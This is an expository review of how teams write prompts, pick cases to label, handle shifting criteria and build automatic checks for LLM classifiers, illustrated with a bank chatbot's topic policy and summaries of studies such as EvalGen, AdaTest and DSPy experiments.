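After four revisions, accuracy had risen by 0.011, or about half a tweet in 50. It improved for nine people, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. Some of these changes may mean very little, because a single tweet changes a person's accuracy by 0.02. The lack of any steady improvement matters more, especially since the scoring method should have favoured the later prompts. Participants wrote those when their views were presumably closest to the ratings they were about to give.

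On average, participants rated the tool 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts, but their impressions of progress were a poor guide to accuracy.

### More cases, explanations and automatic optimisation

He and colleagues gave half the participants 50 rated tweets per round and the other half ten. Some participants could also see GPT-4o's explanation for each rating.

| Group | People | Initial accuracy | After four revisions | End of session | People who had improved by the end |
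|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tweets per round | 10 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 6 |
| 10 tweets per round | 10 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.556 | 3 |
| Explanations | 8 | 0.590 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 2 |
| No explanations | 12 | 0.510 | 0.547 | 0.535 | 7 |

Accuracy improved more in the group that saw more than ten tweets than in the group that saw ten, and more without explanations than with them. This is weak evidence for showing more tweets or hiding explanations, because in both comparisons the group that improved more had started lower, before anyone had seen a rating. A group that starts high by luck will tend to fall back whatever it does next. The groups with ten tweets and with explanations still had the higher accuracy at the end. It makes sense that a larger sample would help, though, since ten tweets may contain no example of a recurring mistake.

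The statistical tests are inconclusive. Accuracy rose significantly over the revisions in the group without explanations (p = 0.027), and squared error rose significantly in the group with ten tweets (p = 0.043). These were the only significant trends in eight tests, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Two people assigned to see explanations also chose not to use them, and He and colleagues counted these two in the group without explanations, so random assignment alone did not determine the groups being compared.

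The explanations may also have changed the participants' own standards. People who had seen them agreed more closely with one another in their hand ratings, with a kappa of 0.333 compared with 0.193 for the rest, and changed their rules significantly less. He and colleagues conclude that the explanations drew people towards the model's way of rating, although the exercise was meant to bring the model closer to theirs. With eight people in the group, this is only suggestive, but it would explain why a tool that participants liked and asked for did not help them.

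Automatic optimisers did not reliably improve the prompts either. He and colleagues ran four methods from DSPy, a library for optimising prompts. The best result came after the first revision, when one method reached an accuracy of 0.565, against 0.536 for the participants' own prompts. By the end of the session, all four methods scored between 0.528 and 0.535, below the participants' 0.546. Participants had saved an average of only 11 examples by then, while DSPy's documentation recommends at least 300 for one of the methods. The experiment shows that these optimisers could not make up for missing labels, but it does not test how well they work with enough of them.

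He and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 cases before writing a prompt. They did not test this advice, because no group in their study started with labels.

### Whether newer models remove the problem

Both user studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and a current model might need less help. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested a newer model but did not study the people who write prompts. They took 46 English test sets from published research and replaced each study's own method with Jev, a 2026 model that returns a probability for every possible answer to a question. They gave Jev a prompt based on the original label definitions, with no labelled examples.

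The prompt alone matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. It did so on all eight where the published method had not learned from the study's human labels, but on only four of the 38 where the method had. Similar models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare mostly succeeded and failed on the same test sets. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard tasks, so the overall success rate is weak evidence of how well a prompt would work on an average project.

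In 18 of the 34 cases where Jev scored lower, they attributed the shortfall mainly to a labelling convention that the label's name did not reveal. Even a better model would need to be told such a convention to follow it. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev interpreted the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Wang's participants had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they used "attack" in a narrower sense than GPT-4 did.

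Writing the conventions into the prompt raised scores by only 2.5 points out of 100 on average, so they account for only part of the gap to the published methods. Labels helped much more. With 500 labelled examples, and several hundred more for choosing between versions, an automatic search over the wording and combination of questions closed a median of 72 per cent of the gap. Each search cost about $1.66 in model use. Adjusting an open model's weights by fine-tuning it on the same labels closed 97 per cent.

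Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough. Trying a prompt takes little effort, but checking whether it worked requires labels.

### Combining rules with labels

A person with limited time can also divide it between rules and labels. INTERVAL, a framework by Karamanolakis and colleagues, starts with 20 labelled texts per category and picks more texts for an expert to label. After each label, it proposes a rule that would give the same label to many other texts. If the expert labels a news story "World", INTERVAL might propose giving that label to every story containing "prime minister". The expert would accept this rule but reject one based on "international", which also appears in business news. A classifier then learns from both the labels and the accepted rules.

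Across six collections of texts, 100 answers from the expert, half about texts and half about rules, produced an average F1 of 0.828. Using all 100 on individual texts produced 0.761, and the mixed approach matched that with ten answers. The mixed approach was still better even if judging a rule took about five times as long as labelling a text. The break-even point ranged from twice as long for sorting questions by type to nine times as long for Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. One rule per text gave most of the benefit. Karamanolakis and colleagues also analysed rules that experts had written for the same six collections and found that a rule's precision mattered more than how many texts it covered.

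The expert in these experiments was a program that accepted or rejected each rule by checking it against the correct labels for all the texts. A real expert has to guess how often a rule based on "prime minister" will give the wrong label, so the gains would probably be smaller in practice.

Li and colleagues tested a combined system called DALL, in which users group phrases with similar meanings and build rules from the groups. For example, "agree with" and "trust" might both go in a group for support, and a rule might label a text "against" if it contains a negation followed by a phrase from that group. The system flags texts that the rules handle badly, and an LLM suggests corrections, further phrases and new rules. In the test, nine people used DALL, nine labelled texts by hand and nine wrote rules as code.

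On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL was about as accurate as hand labelling and clearly better than coded rules. Its advantage was greater on 10,000 tweets, which nobody could label by hand in the time available. DALL's users reached 85 per cent accuracy on the tweets significantly sooner than the other groups. Nine more people reused their rules from the restaurant reviews and also reached high accuracy quickly.

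A follow-up study with 18 people, six per version of the system, suggests why rules alone are not enough. Those who had only the rules soon stopped improving, because they kept coming across texts that their rules already covered. Accuracy was higher when the system also selected texts, and higher still when the LLM also made suggestions. All the participants had a background in computer science, so the filters' intended users might find DALL harder to use. Li and colleagues also compared DALL with automatic labelling by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, so it is unclear whether a plain prompt to a current model would be as accurate as DALL.

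### Which start to choose

The evidence supports different starts for different situations, although no single experiment compares them all with current models.

| Situation | Best start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise the right cases but can't define them | Labels, from which an LLM drafts the prompt | Wang's participants found labelling easiest when their preferences were intuitive |
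| The policy is clear and general | A prompt, checked on a small labelled set | Prompts reached high recall within minutes, but precision stalled |
| The policy concerns particular words, names or events | Rules | People can see exactly why a rule applied |
| Many thousands of texts share recurring patterns | Rules and labels together | One accepted rule can label many texts |
| Categories depend on unwritten conventions, or accuracy is critical | Several hundred labels, then optimisation or fine-tuning | Prompts alone rarely matched methods trained on human labels |

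The bank has a clear and general policy, so it should start with a prompt. If its replies must never mention a competitor, it can also check them against a list of names, which is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt. It should still label 50 to 100 questions first.

Labelling 50 to 100 short texts takes about six to 11 minutes at the pace of Wang's participants, who got through 133 comments in 15 minutes with the labelling system. Ten of the 20 people in the study by He and colleagues spent far longer on revisions that made their prompts worse. With a labelled set, they might have noticed and gone back to an earlier version. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a study of labelling educational dialogue, recommends choosing the version that scores best on held-out labels, which may not be the latest one.

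A set this small reveals large failures better than small improvements. If a prompt's true accuracy is 0.55, its score will usually fall within about 0.10 of that on 100 random cases, and within about 0.14 on 50. Comparing two prompts on the same cases is more precise, because only the cases where they differ affect the result.

Labelling early could also commit people to a standard they have barely thought about. He and colleagues suggest hiding the labelled cases while people revise, showing only the accuracy, and occasionally inviting people to relabel. The cases should also stay out of the prompt so that they remain a fair test.

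Random sampling works badly when the category of interest is rare. *Promptimizer* cites an estimate that hate speech makes up less than 2 per cent of posts on Twitter. A random sample of 100 posts would contain fewer than two examples on average, far too few to measure recall.

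## Choosing which cases people should label

The bank's team has time to label perhaps 100 questions, while customers ask thousands. Which 100 it chooses determines which failures it can see, and so which rules it will write. The team can pick questions at random, look for ones that confuse models, have a model write difficult ones, or collect complaints.

### Random draws and rare failures

A random draw gives every question the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong answers in the sample estimates the share of wrong answers customers receive. When cases are selected because they are likely to be wrong, the sample no longer provides this estimate.

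The weakness of random draws is rare failures. If a failure affects a fraction $f$ of questions, the chance that $k$ random questions include at least one example of it is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

With 100 questions, the team has a 99 per cent chance of seeing a failure that affects one question in 20. The chance falls to 63 per cent for a failure that affects one in 100, and to about 10 per cent for one in 1,000.

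If the category itself is rare, it helps to filter the data broadly before drawing a sample. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility towards immigrants in 277,902 German TikTok comments. They first used a model to keep only the 25,974 comments that discussed immigration. A second model labelled about 22 per cent of those as hostile, so a random sample of 100 would include about 22 such comments. A filter can also discard relevant examples. Hakimi and colleagues rechecked 500 discarded comments and found none about immigration, though they used an LLM for this check too.

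### Cases on which a model is uncertain

The best-known form of active learning is *uncertainty sampling*, in which people label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with LLMs, lists three common measures of uncertainty: the probability of the top label, the gap between the top two labels, and the entropy (spread) of all the probabilities. These measures can select different cases. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one case and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for another. The first case has the smaller gap, but the second is more uncertain by the other two measures because its top probability is lower and its probabilities are more evenly spread.

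In practice, active learning often fails to beat random selection. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 labelled comments and then added 50 at a time, up to 530. They tried four ways of picking the next 50, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, and none reliably beat random draws. This may be partly because they had already filtered the pool and added extra hostile comments, which left less room to improve on random draws. They also cite earlier studies in which active learning failed to beat random selection on text. A person revising an instruction might learn more from one puzzling case than a classifier does, but these experiments can't settle that because they only trained classifiers.

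Li and colleagues point to another difficulty, the *cold start*. With few labels to learn from, a new classifier can't tell which cases would be informative. An LLM with a written instruction can label immediately, but it may not supply usable probabilities, so researchers often ask it to state its confidence. One method tested in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in LLM labelling, trains a small model to predict the LLM's mistakes from its labels and stated confidence. The method then selects cases for people to label, mostly those with the highest predicted error but with 10 per cent drawn uniformly at random.

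That 10 per cent matters because uncertainty sampling misses confident mistakes. If the bank's chatbot wrongly classifies a question about credit scores and job applications as an employment question with high confidence, the question will never reach the top of the list.

### Cases on which models disagree

Several models can also label the same case, and people can look where the votes split. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, six models from six companies labelled what maths tutors said to students, using 29 categories of tutoring move and "none". The researchers measured disagreement on each utterance $u$ by *normalised vote entropy*:

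$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

$p_c$ is the share of votes for label $c$, and $n$ is the number of models. The score is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each gives a different label. Suppose three of six models vote for one label, two for another and one for a third. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the numerator is 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459. Dividing by $\log_2 6$, which is about 2.585, gives about 0.56.

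The score depends on how many labels receive votes as well as on how close the vote is. With six models, a three-three split between two labels scores 0.39, while a four-one-one split across three labels scores 0.48. The bank's chatbot has two options, answer or refuse, so no question can score above 0.39. A team should rank its cases by score rather than use a cut-off from another project.

Collecting votes from different companies' models is worth the extra effort. The researchers also tried to get varied votes from one model by having it imitate different experts, but its labels changed little, with kappas of about 0.68 to 0.90 between versions. Different models imitating the same expert agreed less, with kappas of about 0.48 to 0.64.

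The researchers tested whether disagreement between models reflects real difficulty in single cases, using 825 utterances that two experts had already labelled. Three models voted on each utterance, and the majority label was generally less accurate the more they disagreed. Some of this drop in accuracy is arithmetic, since at least two of the three models must be wrong when all three give different labels. The two experts had initially disagreed on 336 of the 825 utterances, and checking whether the models disagreed on the same ones would be a more direct test of difficulty.

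The evidence for whole labels is stronger. A label's disagreement score is the average $D(u)$ of the utterances that received votes for it, weighted by the number of those votes. If a label gets three votes on an utterance scoring 0.56 and all six on one scoring 0, its score is (3 × 0.56 + 6 × 0) / 9, or 0.19. The researchers calculated these scores on 6,595 utterances that no expert had labelled, sorted the labels by score into three groups of ten, and then compared the models' labels with experts' labels on 4,032 other utterances. With the initial codebook, the weighted F1 (an average across labels that counts common ones more) was 0.660 for the low-disagreement labels, 0.546 for the middle group and 0.295 for the high-disagreement labels. The groups stayed in this order with every later version of the codebook. So a team can learn which definitions need work before an expert has labelled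 anything, at least in a project like this one.

The highest-scoring cases may all show the same confusion. To avoid this, the researchers chose ten utterances for each label they were studying. At each step, they picked the utterance that added the most new competing labels, and they used entropy only to break ties. They also hid the models' votes from the experts.

Many hard cases are hard for people too, so one person's label is least reliable on the cases that this method selects. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, the models' errors clustered on comments that had divided the three annotators. The "correct" label on such a comment is the one that two of the three chose. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 of their comments. The expert agreed with the majority of the original annotators on 88 per cent of these overall, and on 96 per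 cent of those where the annotators had been unanimous.

### Errors that models share

If all six models refuse the question about credit scores, the vote entropy is 0, the question drops to the bottom of the list, and nobody at the bank sees it. Disagreement can reveal an error only if at least one model avoids it or makes a different error.

Models share errors much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of better models may be worse at exposing its remaining mistakes.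 In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models in that study scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. People seem to err more independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a forecasting study, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

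The number of errors that stay hidden depends partly on the size of the panel. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), up to three models answered 1,500 questions about images. On 8.9 per cent of the questions, all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, though some of those will be mistakes in the key. On Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, so all 15 agreed on a wrong answer at most 1.6 per cent of the time. The tests differ too much to attribute the whole improvement to the larger panel. Adding models can only reduce the number of unanimous cases, but a case where only one of 15 models disagrees still scores just 0.09, which puts it too low on the list for a busy team to reach.

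Models are especially likely to make the same errors when a label follows an unwritten convention, as "Incitement to Violence" does in the hateful posts that Šuppa and Kopčan examined. If the models all take the label literally, they will agree on the wrong answer.

The same problem affects people who use models to check human labels. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 31 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators and found that the annotators were wrong in 13. It notes that the annotators may also have been wrong in cases where the model agreed with them.

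### Sampling from every kind of case

Another approach divides the cases into groups and makes sure that people see some from each. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *ScatterShot*, built a system that does this for people who are collecting examples to put in a prompt. One of their tasks was to find dates in sentences and rewrite them in a standard form. ScatterShot sorts sentences into groups, called *slices*, by the phrases that matter to the task, so that sentences with "today" fall together whether they concern photographs or yoga. In round $i$, it scores each slice by

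$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right)\ln n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln i}{m}}$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences in the slice, $m$ is how many of them already have labels, and $k$ is how many of those the model now gets right. The first term favours large slices with many errors, and the second favours slices that people have rarely visited. Take a slice of 19 sentences about holidays, two of them labelled and both wrong. In round ten it scores 4.0. A slice of 200 sentences with words like "today", five of them labelled and all correct, scores 0.7, so the user sees a holiday next.

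In simulations, this raised the F1 for rewriting dates from 66.8 to 70.9 compared with random draws. Wu and colleagues then had ten graduate students build example sets for a second task, rewriting questions and answers. Results kept improving for those who switched from random draws to slices, but got slightly worse for those who switched the other way. One participant said that random draws had "created a false impression of convergence". Another said the stream of failures felt like "an endless blackhole of errors". People who see little besides difficult cases will think the model is worse than it is, and may give up.

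ScatterShot's method of choosing cases misses errors that the model repeats across prompts. Once the model gets 70 per cent of cases right in two consecutive rounds, the system tries three prompts that differ only in the order of their examples. If the three outputs match, it counts the case as correct and doesn't show it to the user. One model run three times shares even more errors across its outputs than three models from different companies do, so matching outputs are weak evidence that the answer is right.

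### Cases that a model writes

The methods described so far all choose from existing cases. A new chatbot has few of these, and existing cases may not include questions that users ask later. Lee and Kahng's system instead generates cases from the instruction. AdaTest, an earlier system, generates them from observed failures.

In AdaTest, described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), the user starts with a few tests on one topic. GPT-3 receives about seven of them, with those closest to failure placed last, and writes dozens more. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and shows the user the few that fail or nearly fail. The user discards invalid tests and files the rest under topics, and the next batch builds on them. One user testing a sentiment model began with "This is not good", which the model handled correctly. After several rounds, they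 reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated positive with 94 per cent confidence.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a plain interface that showed the model's output while they typed. They always used the plain interface first, so practice may have improved their results with AdaTest, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for at most a factor of 2.5.

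They also found that repairs caused new failures, so they ran the search again after every repair. For example, after training on neutral statements about immigration, a sentiment model began to treat "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a successor, AdaTest++, which added a "Not sure" option for cases the user can't judge.

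A search that builds on the failures it has already found can produce many versions of one failure and miss whole topics. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, note that tools for generating test inputs don't guarantee that the inputs are valid or varied. Their method, tested on 46 prompts with existing sets of inputs, picks whichever input is least like those the prompt has already handled correctly. They scored how early failures turned up on a scale from 0 to 100, with random order at about 50, and their best version gained 7 points on average. It gained 34 points on a task about following directions but lost 14 on a logic puzzle, so choosing inputs with varied wording doesn't always reveal varied failures.

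Research on software tests also suggests that varied cases can miss faults. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) reports that forcing a model to vary its test inputs exercised about 13 and 5 per cent more of the code in two programs. But most of the inputs were valid, so they missed the code that handles invalid ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by models ran about as much of the code as tests written by people and included more edge cases, an average of five against three. But without information about the bug, they were unlikely to reach the faulty code. A long and varied list of generated questions may likewise miss the one situation where the bank's instruction is wrong.

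Switching to another company's model for the writing only partly solves the problem. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wenger and Kenett that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another far more than different people's do.

### Failures that users report

Customer complaints come from real use, and they can expose errors that every model shares, because a customer can notice a bad answer without comparing models. But they reveal wrongful refusals better than they reveal answers the model should have refused to give. A customer who is refused help with a question about credit scores has a reason to complain, while one who gets help with an off-topic football question does not. Complaints also miss mistakes that customers can't recognise, such as a plausible but incorrect interest rate.

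Staff can't fully replace the examples that silent customers would have given. Ribeiro and Lundberg had 24 non-experts, half progressive and half conservative, write harmless political comments that a toxicity filter wrongly flagged. Each wrote first from one side's perspective and then from the other's. Independent raters judged whether they might post the comments written from their own side's perspective, and they said yes about twice as often when the writer shared their politics.

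### Dividing 100 labels

No experiment has compared mixtures of all these methods, so the shares below are a judgement based on what each one misses.

| Source of cases | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, held out | 50 | Estimate how often the chatbot errs with real customers |
| Cases on which models disagree | 20 | Show where the instruction is unclear |
| Random draws from cases on which all models agree | 10 | Look for errors that the models share |
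| Cases that a model writes | 10 | Cover situations that customers haven't raised yet |
| Failures that users report | 10 | Add errors that matter to customers |

The team can label the first 50 questions before it writes an instruction, though a score based on so few is rough. The share drawn at random is far larger here than the 10 per cent in *Large Language Model Hacking* because it has to provide a score as well as catch confident mistakes. If a failure among the 50 leads to a new rule, that question is no longer held out, and the team should replace it with another random one.

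The 20 disagreements should cover different confusions, even if some have lower entropy than the cases left out. Ten unanimous cases are a weak check, because if the models are wrong on one in ten of the questions they agree about, the team has only a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error. If it finds one, it should label more unanimous cases and fewer disagreements. Before launch there are no user reports, so the ten labels reserved for them can go to questions written by colleagues who did not help write the instruction.

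## Labelling while the standard is still changing

The bank's team has picked its 100 questions, and someone now has to label them. People start with only a partial idea of what the chatbot should do with each question and work out the rest as they read, so labels from Monday and Friday may follow different standards. Shankar and colleagues observed this criteria drift in users of EvalGen, their tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs. Drift makes old labels unreliable, but it may also mean that people are finding out what they want.

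### How EvalGen chooses a check

In EvalGen, GPT-4 reads the prompt that the user wants to test and proposes criteria in plain language, such as a length limit or a polite tone. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria and decides whether a short program or an LLM judge should apply each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate pass/fail checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and EvalGen uses these grades to pick one check per criterion.

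The choice depends on two measures. *Coverage*, $C$, is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail. The *false failure rate*, $F$, is the share of good outputs that the checks fail. If several checks run together, an output fails when any one of them fails it. EvalGen combines the two measures into an alignment score:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2C(1 - F)}{C + (1 - F)}$$

Suppose someone at the bank grades 20 replies, eight as bad and 12 as good, and EvalGen has two candidate checks for the same criterion. Check A fails six of the bad replies and three of the good ones, so its coverage is 0.75, its false failure rate is 0.25 and its alignment is 0.75. Check B fails four bad replies and no good ones, so its coverage is 0.50, its false failure rate is 0 and its alignment is 0.67. Check A has the higher alignment, but users can cap the false failure rate. With a cap of 20 per cent, as in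 the user study, EvalGen would choose Check B. A bank that would rather review some good replies than miss bad ones would want a higher cap.

A thumbs down doesn't record which criterion the output failed, so even a perfect check on length will have low coverage if most bad outputs are bad for other reasons. Four of the nine people who tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen on two tasks with SPADE, an earlier tool that proposes criteria and picks checks without asking anyone. One task was to extract information from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details, and the other was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task but used criteria that the researchers had chosen.

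| Task | Tool | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Medical | SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Product | EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Product | SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Using human criteria, EvalGen matched or exceeded SPADE's alignment with fewer checks. Some of SPADE's checks tested for things nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone in the medical summaries. SPADE also looked for negative phrases like "never order" in the product descriptions, whereas EvalGen had an LLM judge whether the whole description was positive. Neither tool was good enough to run unsupervised, since both missed two-thirds of the bad medical outputs and failed 39 per cent of the good product descriptions. The researchers knew the outputs well, so their criteria may have been better than a new user's.

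### Nine practitioners change their minds

In the EvalGen user study, nine people who built LLM applications at work had up to 40 minutes to create checks for a simple prompt. The prompt instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to name up to three well-known entities in a tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Seven participants began with criteria, and two graded some outputs first. While grading, one of those two found rules that weren't in the prompt. One participant who began with criteria regretted it and thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

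Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant could not decide whether to let the model list "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

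Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead marked an output as bad twice only to match previous grades. This keeps the grades consistent, but EvalGen then selects checks that fit a standard the person no longer holds.

Ambiguous wording also caused trouble. Two participants each had a criterion against hashtags, and both received a check that looked for the hashtag symbol. This suited the one who wanted "Nike" written without the symbol, but not the one who wanted "Nike" left out altogether. More thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would not have fixed this, because every candidate check was based on the same reading of the criterion.

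Asked whether the checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from one to six out of seven, with a median of four. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. The study had only nine volunteers and one short task, so it establishes that drift happens but not how common or large it is.

### Learning or overfitting

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria for judging a model's outputs before seeing them. They doubt that participants' criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as new mistakes turn up and then regrade the earlier papers.

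Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ask whether such changes are real improvements or a kind of overfitting, in which criteria fit little beyond the outputs someone happened to see. Five dietitians and five maths teachers wrote criteria for an LLM's answers in their field. Ten people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's help did the same, as did five LLMs. They all wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then added or refined criteria after reading three answers.

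Experts wrote many criteria before they saw any answers. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10 per cent for fibre and protein. After reading the answers, experts wrote more about presentation. Dietitians had no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before reading, and wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Their average number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the second count includes only criteria they added or changed, so the fall doesn't mean they had stopped caring about follow-up questions.

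Some of the new criteria were reactions to mistakes in the answers. A dietitian who thought the diets recommended in an answer about weight loss were unsuitable added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other criteria were based on a feature of the answer. One answer opened with the verdict that a cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to give the verdict right away. The experts, the other participants and the LLMs wrote more similar criteria after reading the answers, as one would expect if they were all describing the same text.

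Szymanski and colleagues advise experts to write criteria before they see outputs and, if the budget allows, to return later for a slow review of errors and omissions. They did not test whether this produces better evaluations. They also had no group write a second list without seeing outputs, so some of the criteria added after seeing outputs may have come from the extra 15 minutes of thought.

A criterion's value depends on whether it still makes sense on other outputs, not on where it came from. Giving the verdict first may be an excellent rule even if it came from a model. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 practitioners refining criteria for an LLM judge, and they recommend showing people varied contexts so that their criteria don't become too specific. The bank's team could try each new criterion on a fresh batch of replies, preferably from a different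 model.

Changes that lower the standard to what the model already does deserve more suspicion. The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have had a good reason, or they may have got used to the errors. A dated list of criteria, written before the first output, at least lets someone else notice the change and ask for a reason. Participants in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues also changed their own judgements or switched to another judge model. Either can raise agreement without anyone writing down a new standard.

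### Giving people room to change their minds

The drift in people's standards as they label predates LLMs. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called it *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* and designed a labelling tool around it. In *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a talk that covers this work, Amershi (2016) reported that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. They gave the same label both times to an average of 81.7 per cent of the pages, which means they changed an average of about 37 labels each.

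Six of the nine experts had changed significantly more labels in one direction than in the other, according to a test of symmetry. Random slips should move about as many labels each way, so most of these experts had probably changed their standard as well as making mistakes.

*Structured labelling* lets people sort cases into named groups within each category. Someone labelling pages as "cat" or "not cat" might put pages about lions in a "lions" group under "cat". If they later decide that lions don't count, they can move the whole group to "not cat". They can also split or merge groups. An assisted version recommends groups and shows similar pages to help people decide.

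People who used structured labelling revised their labels more than people who used ordinary labelling, and their labels were more consistent. They also preferred it. Amershi reports that the differences in revisions and consistency were statistically significant (p < 0.04), but not how large they were. More revision can lead to more consistency because a person who changes their mind halfway through ends up with two standards in one dataset unless they revise the early labels.

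Groups are just as useful when the result is an instruction. If the bank's labeller keeps a group called "tax on savings", the team can see that it needs a rule on the subject and which cases the rule would affect. Simard and colleagues recommended labelling such sub-categories even though they don't help the learning algorithm, because they make it easier for the teacher to redefine the category later. They regarded relabelling examples one by one as a huge burden.

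### One standard or many views

When several people label, the team has to decide whose change of mind counts. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish *prescriptive* from *descriptive* labelling. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies the standard in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, each person gives their own view, and the dataset records the differences.

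They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labelled every post as hateful or not. The table gives their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

| Group | What people received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
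| Control | The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group was asked to apply a definition, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions. The definition was a sentence or two long, about the length of the bank's instruction to "answer questions about finance and politely decline all others". The definition evidently left so much open that people filled the gaps with their own views.

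When annotators disagree in prescriptive labelling, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the team should find out which. In descriptive labelling, the disagreement may be a mistake or a difference of opinion that the dataset is supposed to preserve, and the labels alone don't show which. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice between the two approaches open, because the resulting labels neither follow one standard consistently nor record a meaningful range of views.

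The bank needs prescriptive labels, since its chatbot has to follow one policy. A labeller who comes to disagree with a rule should keep applying it, record the objection and propose a change. If they start labelling differently on their own, the test set will reflect a policy that nobody has approved. A person filtering comments on their own videos can change how they label right away, because their current view is the policy. No guidelines will remove all disagreement, and a team may want to record individual views before it chooses a policy.

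### What a clearer codebook can do

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether clearer rules reduce disagreement. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and, alongside 13 LLMs, labelled 100 texts for each task. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

The three people agreed poorly on one task about an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the people, with several reaching 0.54 to 0.64.

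This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single task, and the original codebook left plenty of room for improvement because it relied on what the published article said about the category. The same three people wrote the new rules and applied them to texts they had already read, so they may have shared an understanding that the codebook doesn't contain. The models had only the text of the codebook, so their better agreement suggests that the new wording caused some of the improvement.

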